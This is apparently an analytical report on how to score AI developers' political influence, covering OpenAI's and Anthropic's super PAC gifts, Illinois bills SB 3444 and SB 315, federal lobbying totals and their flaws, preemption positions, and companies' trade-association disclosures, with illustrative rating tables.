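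Brockman told WIRED that his giving served OpenAI's mission, which he called "bigger than companies", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. In autumn 2026 he also signed President Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement on OpenAI's behalf. His main co-donor, Andreessen Horowitz, is an investor in OpenAI, so all the largest known donors would gain if looser rules made the company more valuable.

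In September, Brockman told colleagues that he and his wife had no plans to give more, because the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company". Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats* quotes the message, which the New York Times obtained. The message shows that the gift affected OpenAI's reputation and that Brockman cared about this, but not that OpenAI had wanted the gift.

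Inc. (2026) reports that some of the company's employees questioned Chris Lehane about the super PAC at a meeting in May, and that some gave their own money to the side that favours regulation. Sneha Revanur of Encode, who sits on FLI's panel, took these donations as a sign that staff felt free to oppose their leaders.

A rater who attributed individuals' political activity to OpenAI would have to count those donations too, along with the $25 million that the Brockmans gave to MAGA Inc., a super PAC supporting Trump, and the fundraiser that Lehane co-hosted for Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator. Together, these don't form a company position. Even a large gift doesn't necessarily reflect the views of the donor's company. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections, and few people would read that as xAI's view of safety testing.

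A gift from a company's president is still better evidence of the company's position than a gift from an engineer, particularly if it supports something the company was asking for at the time. In 2025 OpenAI and Leading the Future both wanted federal rules to replace state ones, so the gift was consistent with the company's position that year. It was much less consistent with OpenAI's position by July 2026, when Lehane praised New York's frontier AI law as part of a shared national approach, only weeks after Leading the Future had helped defeat the law's sponsor.

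The best solution is to record the gift under Brockman's name, with its date, and slightly lower the estimate of OpenAI's support for safety rules in 2025. FLI did something similar by listing the super PAC in OpenAI's entry alongside Lehane's statement that the company does not directly fund any super PACs. Its panel then criticised OpenAI for the "connection" without saying how much it should count.

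Meta and Google are simpler cases because the companies themselves back political groups. Super PACs they back had spent $10.7 million on ten California legislative races by May 2026, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026).

### Anthropic's gifts

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safeguards and planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties. By October, Anthropic had given at least $40 million, according to Reuters. Public First Action opposes federal preemption of state AI laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called such preemption "too blunt". Anthropic made these gifts in its own name, and they match its stated position.

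The match between Anthropic's political gifts and its public positions does not prove that the company is sincere. The $40 million it gave is far more than public statements cost, but it is small relative to the company's value. Anthropic had reportedly agreed in May to raise funds at a valuation of $900 billion, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, so its gifts came to less than 0.005% of that valuation. The payments also show only that Anthropic wanted a certain outcome, not why.

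Anthropic has plausible commercial reasons to support safety rules. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, believes that some large companies exaggerate extreme risks to obtain rules that shut out smaller competitors. Anthropic also markets itself as the careful developer, and laws that reward care would help it do so. But federal requirements could reduce its profits by delaying new models, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public when it made the later gifts.

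A sincere company and a self-interested one could both have written these cheques. To tell them apart, researchers would need a rule that Anthropic's leaders consider important for safety but that would burden Anthropic more than its rivals. None of the frontier AI bills clearly qualifies, because their main duties fall on all the largest developers. The gifts are therefore good evidence that Anthropic's spending is consistent with its public positions, but weak evidence of its motive. The same applies to Andreessen and Horowitz, whose money matches both their opinions and their investments.

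### The November 2026 midterms

Public First, the network around Public First Action, outspent Leading the Future. The spending figures and election results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report from election week.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm ($50 million); the Brockmans ($25 million) | Anthropic (at least $40 million) |
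| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future had the higher success rate, 85% against 59%, largely because it backed candidates who were going to win anyway. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED analysis summarised in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The group's network spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

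Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks campaigned mostly in the primaries and largely stayed out of the general elections. According to Fortune (2026), the Bores primary was the only race in which the two sides had opposed each other directly until late June. Public First spent nearly twice as much as the other side and lost. In November, however, it helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had each written a state AI law.

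A donor whose candidate wins may also still not get the policy it wants. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. A rater should therefore score what a donor was trying to achieve, not how many of its candidates won.

### SB 3444 and the liability shield

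State senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in the Illinois General Assembly on 4 February 2026. The bill would have exempted developers from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. It defined critical harms as mass casualties or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused either by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime for a person. The bill would have protected careless developers, although carelessness is the usual ground for suing a company after an accident.

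To get this protection, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report. The protocol had to summarise the developer's tests, risk thresholds and precautions, but the bill set no minimum standard for any of them. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's Code of Practice or signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. In August 2025, Lehane had asked California to recognise the same two alternatives.

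Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for SB 3444 on OpenAI's behalf in the spring and warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". Jamie Radice, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company supported approaches like the bill's because they would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. Cunningham called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI". Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time".

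Anthropic lobbied to change the bill or stop it. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, said that a good transparency law should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to Gizmodo's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois*. He exaggerated by saying "all", since the bill would have left reckless developers liable. But his objection fits Anthropic's lobbying in 2024, when the company wanted California to rely mainly on liability after a catastrophe instead of enforcement before one. SB 3444 would have removed most liability of that kind in Illinois.

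### Both companies endorse SB 315

On 13 May, Illinois senators announced SB 315, which would require yearly independent audits. Moore (2026) reported in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* that OpenAI endorsed the bill the same day and that Anthropic's lobbyist told a Senate committee his client supported it too. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said that the country should ultimately have national standards, but that state laws were creating "a de facto nationwide approach" in the meantime.

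That week Niedermeyer also told the Illinois Senate in writing that OpenAI did "not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said the company had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety. She wrote that OpenAI had been silent about the safe harbor and that "some took it as an endorsement".

This explanation is hard to accept because nobody could support SB 3444 and stay neutral on the shield, which was the whole point of the bill. The bill did not require developers to publish a protocol or report, and those that published neither would only have gone without the protection. Still, Niedermeyer's disavowal was clear, and a rater should count it from the day she made it.

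The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, according to CNHI. SB 3444 missed its deadline a day later and went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The House passed SB 315 on 27 May (Perlo, *Illinois Legislature passes historic AI bill that would require third-party safety audits*, 2026), by 110–0 according to the law firm Akerman. Governor Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July, despite opposition from CCIA and other trade associations.

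Anthropic wanted more than SB 315 and also supported HB 4705, a House bill that would have required child protection plans for chatbots that minors were likely to use. Senator Mary Edly-Allen had sponsored a similar bill in the Senate, but she switched to the narrower SB 315 after negotiations that identified "recommendations and red lines". OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbyists in the state capital, but Moore doesn't say whose red lines kept the child protection plans out. If they were OpenAI's, its endorsement would deserve less credit.

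### "Reverse federalism"

Lehane calls OpenAI's strategy in the states "reverse federalism". Several large states pass matching laws, which become a national standard in practice and a model for Congress, instead of Congress overriding the states. He told Politico that California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate AI anyway, and that the only question was "what kind" of rules they would choose.

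Lehane (2026) gives OpenAI's fullest account of the idea in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published nine days after Pritzker signed SB 315. He says state laws should share three elements: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warns that adding more would lead to "policy creep", and says states should leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

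There is a good case for matching state laws, because developers would find them easier to follow than different duties in every state, and states can act while Congress is deadlocked. But a common standard could also become an upper limit, written with the help of the companies it regulates. Lehane modelled the plan on the technology industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws. Many privacy advocates saw those laws as gifts to the industry, partly because they did not let people sue over violations.

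The Illinois case suggests that the limit can move. Illinois added audits, which the California and New York laws don't require, and Lehane then included audits in his list of shared elements. In *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, Hashim argues that every stricter state law strengthens safety advocates in federal negotiations, and that audits are now the "table stakes" for any deal in Congress.

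OpenAI's goal has changed less than its methods. It argued in 2024 that frontier safety was a federal matter, supported preemption in 2025 and turned to the states in 2026, each time preferring a single standard to many. Lehane's account makes this history look more planned than it was. He presents California's law as the first step in the strategy, although OpenAI had asked California to accept other frameworks in place of the state's own rules. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Politico that everything OpenAI did before Illinois looked "extremely reactive and haphazard".

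### The charge of backtracking

FLI's reviewers accused OpenAI of "backtracking on Illinois legislation within a month" because of SB 3444, which is missing from FLI's evidence sheet. The timing roughly fits, since OpenAI was defending the bill in April and disowned its main provision in mid-May.

But "backtracking" suggests a retreat from safety, and OpenAI had moved from supporting a bill that protected developers to supporting one that required audits of them. FLI's scale rewards companies for supporting stronger standards, so the change should have helped OpenAI's grade. The reviewers had better reason to doubt that the new position would last, because a company that reverses itself within weeks may do so again. So far, OpenAI has kept its new position. In July, Lehane listed independent audits among the duties a federal law should impose, and in August the company asked California to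 strengthen SB 53.

### Scoring a company that changes its position

OpenAI's rating depends heavily on when a rater scores it. The scores below are illustrative and use InfluenceMap's scale from −2 to +2. They cover only the company's own positions on state frontier AI laws, so they leave out Brockman's gift and OpenAI's support for preemption.

| Date | OpenAI's position | Score |
|---|---|---|
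| August 2024 | Opposed SB 1047 | −2 |
| August 2025 | Asked California to accept other frameworks in place of its own rules | −1 |
| After 29 September 2025 | Supported SB 53 once Newsom had signed it | +1 |
| April 2026 | Supported SB 3444 | −2 |
| May 2026 | Endorsed SB 315 | +2 |
| August 2026 | Asked California to strengthen SB 53 | +2 |

A rater could use only the latest position, average all of them, or give credit only for support that came before a law was likely to pass. Under the last rule, the rater leaves out late support and averages the rest. OpenAI's support for SB 53 clearly came too late to count. Whether its endorsement of SB 315 also came too late is debatable, so the table shows the result with and without that endorsement.

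| Rule | End of April 2026 | End of June 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest position only | −2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Average of all positions | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Early support only, counting SB 315 | −1.7 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Early support only, not counting SB 315 | −1.7 | −1.7 | −0.8 |

Under the first rule, OpenAI goes from the worst possible score to the best in about a month. If FLI had stopped collecting evidence at the end of April instead of on 3 June, OpenAI's latest position on state law would have been its support for the liability shield. The rule is useful to a legislator who wants to know where OpenAI stands today, but a company can exploit it with late endorsements.

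The average is harder to exploit but slower to reflect a change in position. OpenAI's two strongest acts of support in 2026 raise its average only to zero, because its earlier opposition still counts in full. The average also depends on disputed entries. A rater who accepted Niedermeyer's explanation and dropped SB 3444 would give OpenAI +0.4 in December. A rater who attributed Brockman's gift to the company, scored it −2 and kept all the other entries would give OpenAI −0.3.

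The rule on early support is the best measure of whether a company helped a law pass, but someone must decide when passage became likely. Lehane said that Illinois was going to regulate, and the lopsided votes suggest he was right. The audit requirement was less certain to pass. New York had dropped a similar requirement after industry opposition, and Calvin had expected OpenAI to ask Illinois to do the same. The endorsement pleasantly surprised him, and he thought it looked like "a deliberate reset". OpenAI therefore deserves credit for supporting the audits, but little for the parts of SB 315 that resemble laws already in force in other states.

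Raters could avoid guessing by choosing a fixed cut-off, such as the legislature's final vote. OpenAI would get credit for endorsing SB 315 two weeks before that vote, and Anthropic for endorsing SB 53 before its final vote. OpenAI's support for SB 53 and Meta's positive comments about it would get no credit. A company could still wait until it was sure of losing and endorse the bill the day before the vote, so raters should publish the date of each endorsement next to the score.

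## Federal lobbying spending in 2026 and the public calls for regulation

In autumn 2026, the heads of the leading AI developers were calling urgently for regulation, and three AI companies had just spent record sums on federal lobbying. Critics drew conclusions from this spending, although federal lobbying reports list the amount spent and the topics but not the position a company took. This makes lobbying spending harder to interpret than a donation to a super PAC, which goes to a group with known aims.

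### What the companies asked for

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had all called for more government oversight by mid-September, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation. Trump and Congress are not rushing* (2026). President Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy". Amodei and Altman said the most advanced American models were dangerous enough to need regulation and independent testing before release, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*.

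It was less clear who would do the testing. OpenAI's representatives said the labs needed independent auditors if the government wouldn't regulate. Amodei suggested that outside evaluators such as the nonprofit METR could help vet Anthropic's safety practices. Conrad Stosz used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency that tests models developers submit voluntarily. He pointed out that the companies weren't asking for more oversight from that agency and intended to set their own terms for audits and choose their own evaluators. Stosz now works for a lab that does such evaluations, so he has a stake in the outcome, but he is right that a company could lobby against compulsory government tests and still keep a promise of independent testing by hiring an auditor itself.

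On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. Trump called the agreement morally binding, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The agreement has no legal force, so a company that opposes every safety bill could sign it without contradicting itself. Nvidia signed even though its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told Trump he agreed that there was too much alarm about AI.

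Google and Meta promised outside audits after their trade association, CCIA, told Governor Pritzker in June that no credible system for auditing frontier developers existed. Neither company made that argument in its own name. Either they promised something they couldn't yet deliver, or CCIA's case against the Illinois audits was weaker than it claimed.

### What the companies spent

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. That was 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier.

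The table below gives each company's totals in millions of dollars. The latest figures come from Infobae for those three companies and from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, for Meta. Most of the earlier figures come from three Axios articles, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Nvidia's second-quarter figure comes from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The approximate entries are based on the companies' usual spending levels, as described in UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

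| Company | July–Sept 2025 | Jan–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Google | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.57 | Usually over 3 |
| Microsoft | 2.0 | At least 2 | 2.69 | At least 2 |
| Nvidia | Under 2 | Under 2 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | About 1 or less | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 1 or less | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbying spending is growing fast from a low base, but Meta still spends nearly three times as much as Anthropic and almost four times as much as OpenAI. Higher spending does not necessarily mean more opposition to safety rules. Anthropic spends more than OpenAI, but it endorsed California's SB 53 before the bill passed, while OpenAI asked the state to accept other frameworks instead.

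### Why the totals mislead

The three companies' own figures for the third quarter add up to $5.79 million, not $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting. Companies may use either the lobbying law's definition of lobbying or the tax code's, and Nvidia used the tax code's while the other two used the lobbying law's. The different definitions make Nvidia's figure hard to compare with the others, but they can't explain the gap, because they don't change what the three figures add up to.

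POGO more likely added the fees that outside lobbying firms reported receiving from the three companies. Outside firms report separately for each client, but a company's own total is supposed to include what it pays them, so adding the two risks counting the same money twice. By the companies' own figures, their combined spending rose roughly 30% between the second and third quarters, so spending did increase even if POGO's total is too high.

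Counts of Google's spending differ even more. For the second quarter of 2026, Axios reports $3.57 million for Google, while Issue One reports $5.3 million for its parent company, Alphabet. For the first quarter, Axios reports $2.9 million, while Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports $4.1 million. Issue One's figures may be higher because they include Alphabet's other subsidiaries or spending on outside firms.

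Google has left executives' lobbying out of its own figure since early 2020, when, Tech Transparency Project found, it moved its in-house lobbyists into a new subsidiary, Google Client Services LLC. According to Campaign for Accountability, the parent company then had no lobbyists of its own and reasoned that it no longer had to register.

The lobbying law's definition covers only federal officials, so Anthropic's spending on SB 53 appears in California's records instead. The tax code's broader definition also covers state lobbying and appeals to the public about legislation, so Nvidia's total may include spending that Anthropic's and OpenAI's totals exclude. Federal totals can also reveal little about trade associations' lobbying in the states. NetChoice reported $60,000 of federal lobbying for April to June 2026, according to Issue One, but that figure gives no indication that it asked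 Illinois Governor JB Pritzker to veto SB 315 in the same quarter.

The lobbying totals also exclude most public relations work. The September warnings were essays, social media posts and speeches to the United Nations, and they probably influenced the debate more than many meetings with congressional staff did.

#### Chips, contracts and copyright

Much of the lobbying has little to do with safety rules. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy compares AI to semiconductors on export controls, to telecoms or power on infrastructure, to defence on government contracts and to social media on liability, "all at the same time". *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (PYMNTS, 2026) quotes him in its summary of a Financial Times report.

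Some of the increase in Anthropic's lobbying spending may have paid for getting its products back on the market. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, which took its models offline and started a scramble to negotiate, according to Axios. Anthropic's second-quarter filing also covers Defense Department purchasing, AI in health care and funding for the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme.

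Google's first-quarter filing, which Quiver Quantitative reproduces in part, lists online advertising first, then copyright, patents and the NO FAKES Act, a bill on digital replicas of people. An outside firm's report in the U.S. Senate's database lists antitrust lobbying for Google and names a bill on app stores.

#### No direction

Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", referring to both campaign donations and lobbying. The claim is false for donations, because Anthropic has donated to Public First Action, and the lobbying reports can't support it. POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight.

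Other critics report lobbying spending in a context that suggests which side the companies were on. Minkin, in *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, reports that eight companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025 "as Congress weighed" a ban on state AI rules. The timing doesn't show that most of the money was spent on lobbying about the ban. The eight include ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, which had its own fight with Congress.

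POGO's $7.5 million may include money that companies spent lobbying against each other. Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls in the third quarter. Nvidia sells the chips that these controls restrict, and Anthropic had quit the trade association ITI over the issue.

The third-quarter totals are also hard to compare with the September statements because the reports cover July to September as a whole and don't give dates for individual contacts. Most of the lobbying could have come before the statements. The reports for October to December, due in January 2027, will be the first to cover only lobbying done after the statements.

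### Counting lobbyists and bills instead

Researchers have tried to separate AI lobbying from lobbying on other issues by counting people or bills. For Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady found that 3,570 lobbyists, 26% of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles at least once in 2025, up from 11% in 2022. They also counted each lobbyist once for every client and found 6,110 lobbyist-client pairs, an increase of 265% in three years. Unlike the first count, this one rises when a lobbyist already working on AI takes on more AI clients.

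However, a single mention of AI in a year is enough for a lobbyist to be counted. Intuit, which makes tax software, comes fourth with 51 lobbyists, behind the US Chamber of Commerce with 91, Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. These lobbyists work on other subjects too, and some may have spent only an hour on AI.

Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that the surge "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Their count can't establish that, because it also doesn't show whether clients lobbied for or against regulation. Non-corporate clients such as unions, universities and advocacy groups made up 18% of the pairs, and some of them presumably wanted more regulation. Congress also fails to act for reasons unrelated to AI lobbying. Senator Mark Warner told the Associated Press that lawmakers "never do anything until we have a holy heck moment".

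*Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a Georgetown University study by Dinesh, counts the bills that eight companies lobbied on in 2024. The companies' lists add up to 401 bills and resolutions, of which 84 (21%) had artificial intelligence, algorithms or deepfakes in the title. These totals count a bill once for each company that lobbied on it.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | $7.5 million, July–September 2026 | Covers every topic; may count outside firms twice |
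| Lobbyists working on AI | 3,570 in 2025 | One mention counts as much as a year's work |
| Lobbyist–client pairs on AI | 6,110 in 2025 | Same, and one busy lobbyist can count many times |
| Bills with AI in the title | 84 of 401 in 2024 | Ignores what is in the bill; counts shared bills repeatedly |
| Fees for AI-related lobbying | Almost $130 million in 2025 | Filings don't divide fees by topic |

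The last figure is from Bloomberg Government.

These measures rank the companies differently. Microsoft had more AI lobbyists than Meta in 2025 and lobbied on almost three times as many AI bills in 2024, but Meta spends more than twice as much on lobbying. The rough estimates below show how much the ranking can change. They give the share of each second-quarter total that went to AI, assuming that each company divided its money in proportion to the bills it lobbied on and that the shares from 2024 still held.

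| Company | Bills in 2024 | AI in the title | Share | Spending, April–June 2026 | Estimated AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 4 | 100% | $1.97m | $2.0m |
| Meta | 43 | 11 | 26% | $5.99m | $1.5m |
| OpenAI | 9 | 9 | 100% | $1.2m | $1.2m |
| Google | 103 | 22 | 21% | $3.57m | $0.8m |
| Microsoft | 126 | 30 | 24% | $2.69m | $0.6m |

Anthropic moves from fourth place to first. Neither assumption is reliable, and Anthropic's interests have certainly widened since 2024, so these estimates are too uncertain to quote as findings. But they show that a big company's total lobbying spending can make it look far more active on AI than it is.

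A bill's title also doesn't reliably show what the bill covers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic lobbied on the AI Overwatch Act, which deals with export controls, and on AI provisions in the Kids Online Safety Act. Dinesh's filter would count the first as an AI bill and miss the second.

### What the named bills add

The free-text part of a filing is more useful than the total because it shows which decisions a company tried to influence. Besides those two bills, Anthropic listed Trump's executive order renaming AI "superintelligence" and the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make data center developers pay their sites' electricity costs. OpenAI listed copyright, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, oversight of AI safety and antitrust protection for sharing information, according to UA.News.

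OpenAI's antitrust entry fits its public message. Its representatives said they had talked with Anthropic, Google and others about pausing development. Competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law. Protection from antitrust claims would help them coordinate on safety, but it might also help them coordinate on other things, so a rater would want to see the wording OpenAI asked for.

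The phrase "oversight of AI safety" is much less informative, because OpenAI could have written it whether it had asked for a licensing agency, voluntary standards or no new rules at all. A rater has to use the company's public positions and documents to find out which it asked for, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out.

### Positions on preemption

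Preemption is a good issue for combining lobbying filings with public positions, because it concerns every large developer and companies have taken different sides.

A rater still has to record what a company wants in place of the state laws, since equally strict federal rules wouldn't weaken regulation.

In 2025, all five companies answered the same questions in a federal consultation for the government's AI Action Plan. According to Dinesh, Google explicitly asked for federal preemption of a "patchwork" of state laws. OpenAI wanted Congress or the administration to override state rules on the security of frontier models, and proposed a "voluntary partnership" between companies and the federal government. It cited SB 1047 as an example, although Newsom had already vetoed that bill. Microsoft complained that conflicting rules diverted money from innovation to compliance, and preferred voluntary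 standards led by industry. Meta prioritized open models.

| Company | Position on preemption | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opposes blocking state laws without adequate federal rules; would prefer one federal standard | Amodei called preemption "too blunt"; gifts by October 2026 to a group that opposes it |
| OpenAI | Supported it in 2025; now wants matching state laws to lead to a federal law with audits | Lehane's post of July 2026; request to California in August 2026 |
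| Google | Supports it | 2025 consultation response |
| Microsoft | Wants uniform rules; probably supports it | 2025 consultation response; backed Senator Ted Cruz's AI framework |
| Meta | Probably supports it | Backed Cruz's framework |

Cruz had tried earlier in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, so a company's support for his framework may mean that it wants to override state laws. But that support is weaker evidence than a direct request from the company.

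The Tech Oversight Project asserted in April 2026, in *$653 Million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists*, that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft, among others, were pushing for "blanket AI preemption". The phrase is the campaign group's own summary of the companies' positions, and it fits Google better than the others. OpenAI began endorsing state laws the following month. Its position changed within about a year, which is a reason to give dates for the positions of Google, Microsoft and Meta too, rather than assume they still hold.

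Spending figures also don't measure whether lobbying succeeded. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the industry had failed resoundingly to persuade Congress to block state AI rules, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). She still thought the second quarter of 2026 had gone well for the companies, because little else about regulation had changed. She blamed their lobbying for the government's reliance on soft signals instead of enforceable rules.

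Dinesh found that the Action Plan adopted many of the companies' requests, including Meta's proposal for a nationwide data center permit. The adoption of such a specific request is good evidence of influence. The plan's general preference for less regulation is weaker evidence, because the Trump administration would have favored that without lobbying. The plan also called for stricter enforcement of export controls, although Google, OpenAI and Meta had all asked for looser rules.

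### Hypocrisy or self-interest?

Public Citizen made the bluntest accusation, shortly before the September statements. Dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, had published an open letter warning of AI cyberattacks and asking governments to fund cyber defence and give hospitals and water utilities access to defensive AI. JB Branch, who directs Public Citizen's work on federal AI policy, accused the industry of hypocrisy that was "equal parts staggering and disgusting", according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*. In his view, the industry had fought meaningful regulation for years and was now asking for help with dangers it had created. He argued that if the threat is serious enough to need urgent government action, it also calls for binding rules and independent oversight.

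That last argument is strong, and the open letter did ask for money and access rather than duties for developers. But Branch treats "Big Tech" as if it had one position. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed SB 315, with its compulsory independent audits, three months earlier. The charge fits OpenAI's record in 2024 and 2025 better than its conduct in 2026, and it fits Anthropic poorly, though Anthropic did try to weaken SB 1047.

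Other critics think the companies do want regulation, but for selfish reasons. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, told the Associated Press that they were building "a wall or a moat" and "using the safety as the reason". In his account, a reputation for caution attracts investors and deals for computing power, making both harder for smaller competitors to get. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026) reports a related fear that the push for safety will sideline American companies that favour open-source models.

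An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. This is true and counts against the idea that Anthropic invented its concern to impress the stock market, but a company can hold a view for years and still profit from it. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models and that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". A pause costs money, so it is better evidence of concern than a speech. But her defense of OpenAI's voluntary measures did not answer the critics' question about what the company wants from the law.

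The criticism that OpenAI wants strict rules as a barrier to competitors is hard to combine with the criticism that it secretly fights those rules. A company could do both only by supporting rules that hurt its rivals and opposing those that hurt itself. So far the state laws give limited support to the theory of a legal barrier, because the revenue thresholds in SB 53 and SB 315 exempt small competitors from the main duties. This objection doesn't apply to Rolfes's version of the theory, which depends on reputation rather than law.

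Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now leads an advocacy organisation, has a different complaint. He thinks the companies' talk about danger uses up political will that could have produced real restrictions. A company might have that effect even if it is sincere, and comparing its statements with its lobbying would not detect the effect.

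## Company disclosure and shareholder requests

Federal lobbying reports don't show which trade associations a company pays, how much it pays them, or where it disagrees with them. Several large developers publish some of this information on their websites, and investors have asked for more.

### What the companies publish

| Company | Associations listed | Dues |
|---|---|---|
| Google | The politically active groups that got the most from its US policy team in 2025 | Not given |
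| Meta | A "representative" list for 2025 | Not given |
| Microsoft | 20 groups in fiscal 2024, none paid less than $25,000 | In bands, with the amount each group spent on lobbying |
| Amazon | Every group that got $10,000 or more from its policy office in 2025 | Not given for 2023, according to a shareholder proposal |

All four companies add a disclaimer. Google says it doesn't endorse a group's "entire agenda". Meta says a membership "should not be viewed as an endorsement of any particular organisation or policy". Microsoft calls it "unrealistic" to expect any group to agree with the company on everything, and Amazon says it "may not agree with all the positions" of the groups it funds.

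The companies are right that membership doesn't prove agreement, but none of the four policies names an association position that the company rejects. A company could publish the same disclaimer whether it shared CCIA's view of SB 315 or strongly opposed it, so a disclaimer shouldn't change a rater's estimate of what the company thinks. It also doesn't reduce the company's responsibility for lobbying that its dues help pay for.

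Google goes further than a disclaimer and forbids associations to use its dues for "political expenditures". It repeats the ban in a letter with every payment and says it may stop paying a group that breaks it. The ban presumably covers elections rather than lobbying, since it would make little sense to pay a lobbying organisation and forbid it to lobby. If so, it wouldn't have stopped CCIA from asking for a veto in Illinois. An association can also comply with the ban by spending Google's dues on lobbying and another member's dues on campaigns.

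Google's statement about its own election spending is similarly narrow. The company says it has so far chosen not to make independent expenditures for or against candidates. Politico's report that Google backs a super PAC in California doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the company also gives money to state committees, which can spend it themselves.

#### What the lists add

Meta's list includes both TechNet and NetChoice, which fills a gap in the evidence on the state bills. The Future of Life Institute counted TechNet's opposition to SB 53 against Google alone, although Meta also had a tie to TechNet that year. Both companies list Tech:NYC, and Google also lists the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers that works on safety. Both lists are for 2025, so they are good evidence about SB 53 and the RAISE Act but weaker evidence about the letters of June 2026.

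Neither list is complete, and Meta's does not seem carefully edited, since it names the LAX Coastal Chamber of Commerce twice. InfluenceMap's *Meta (formerly Facebook)* also criticises the company for listing mainly US organisations and leaving out their positions on climate policy.

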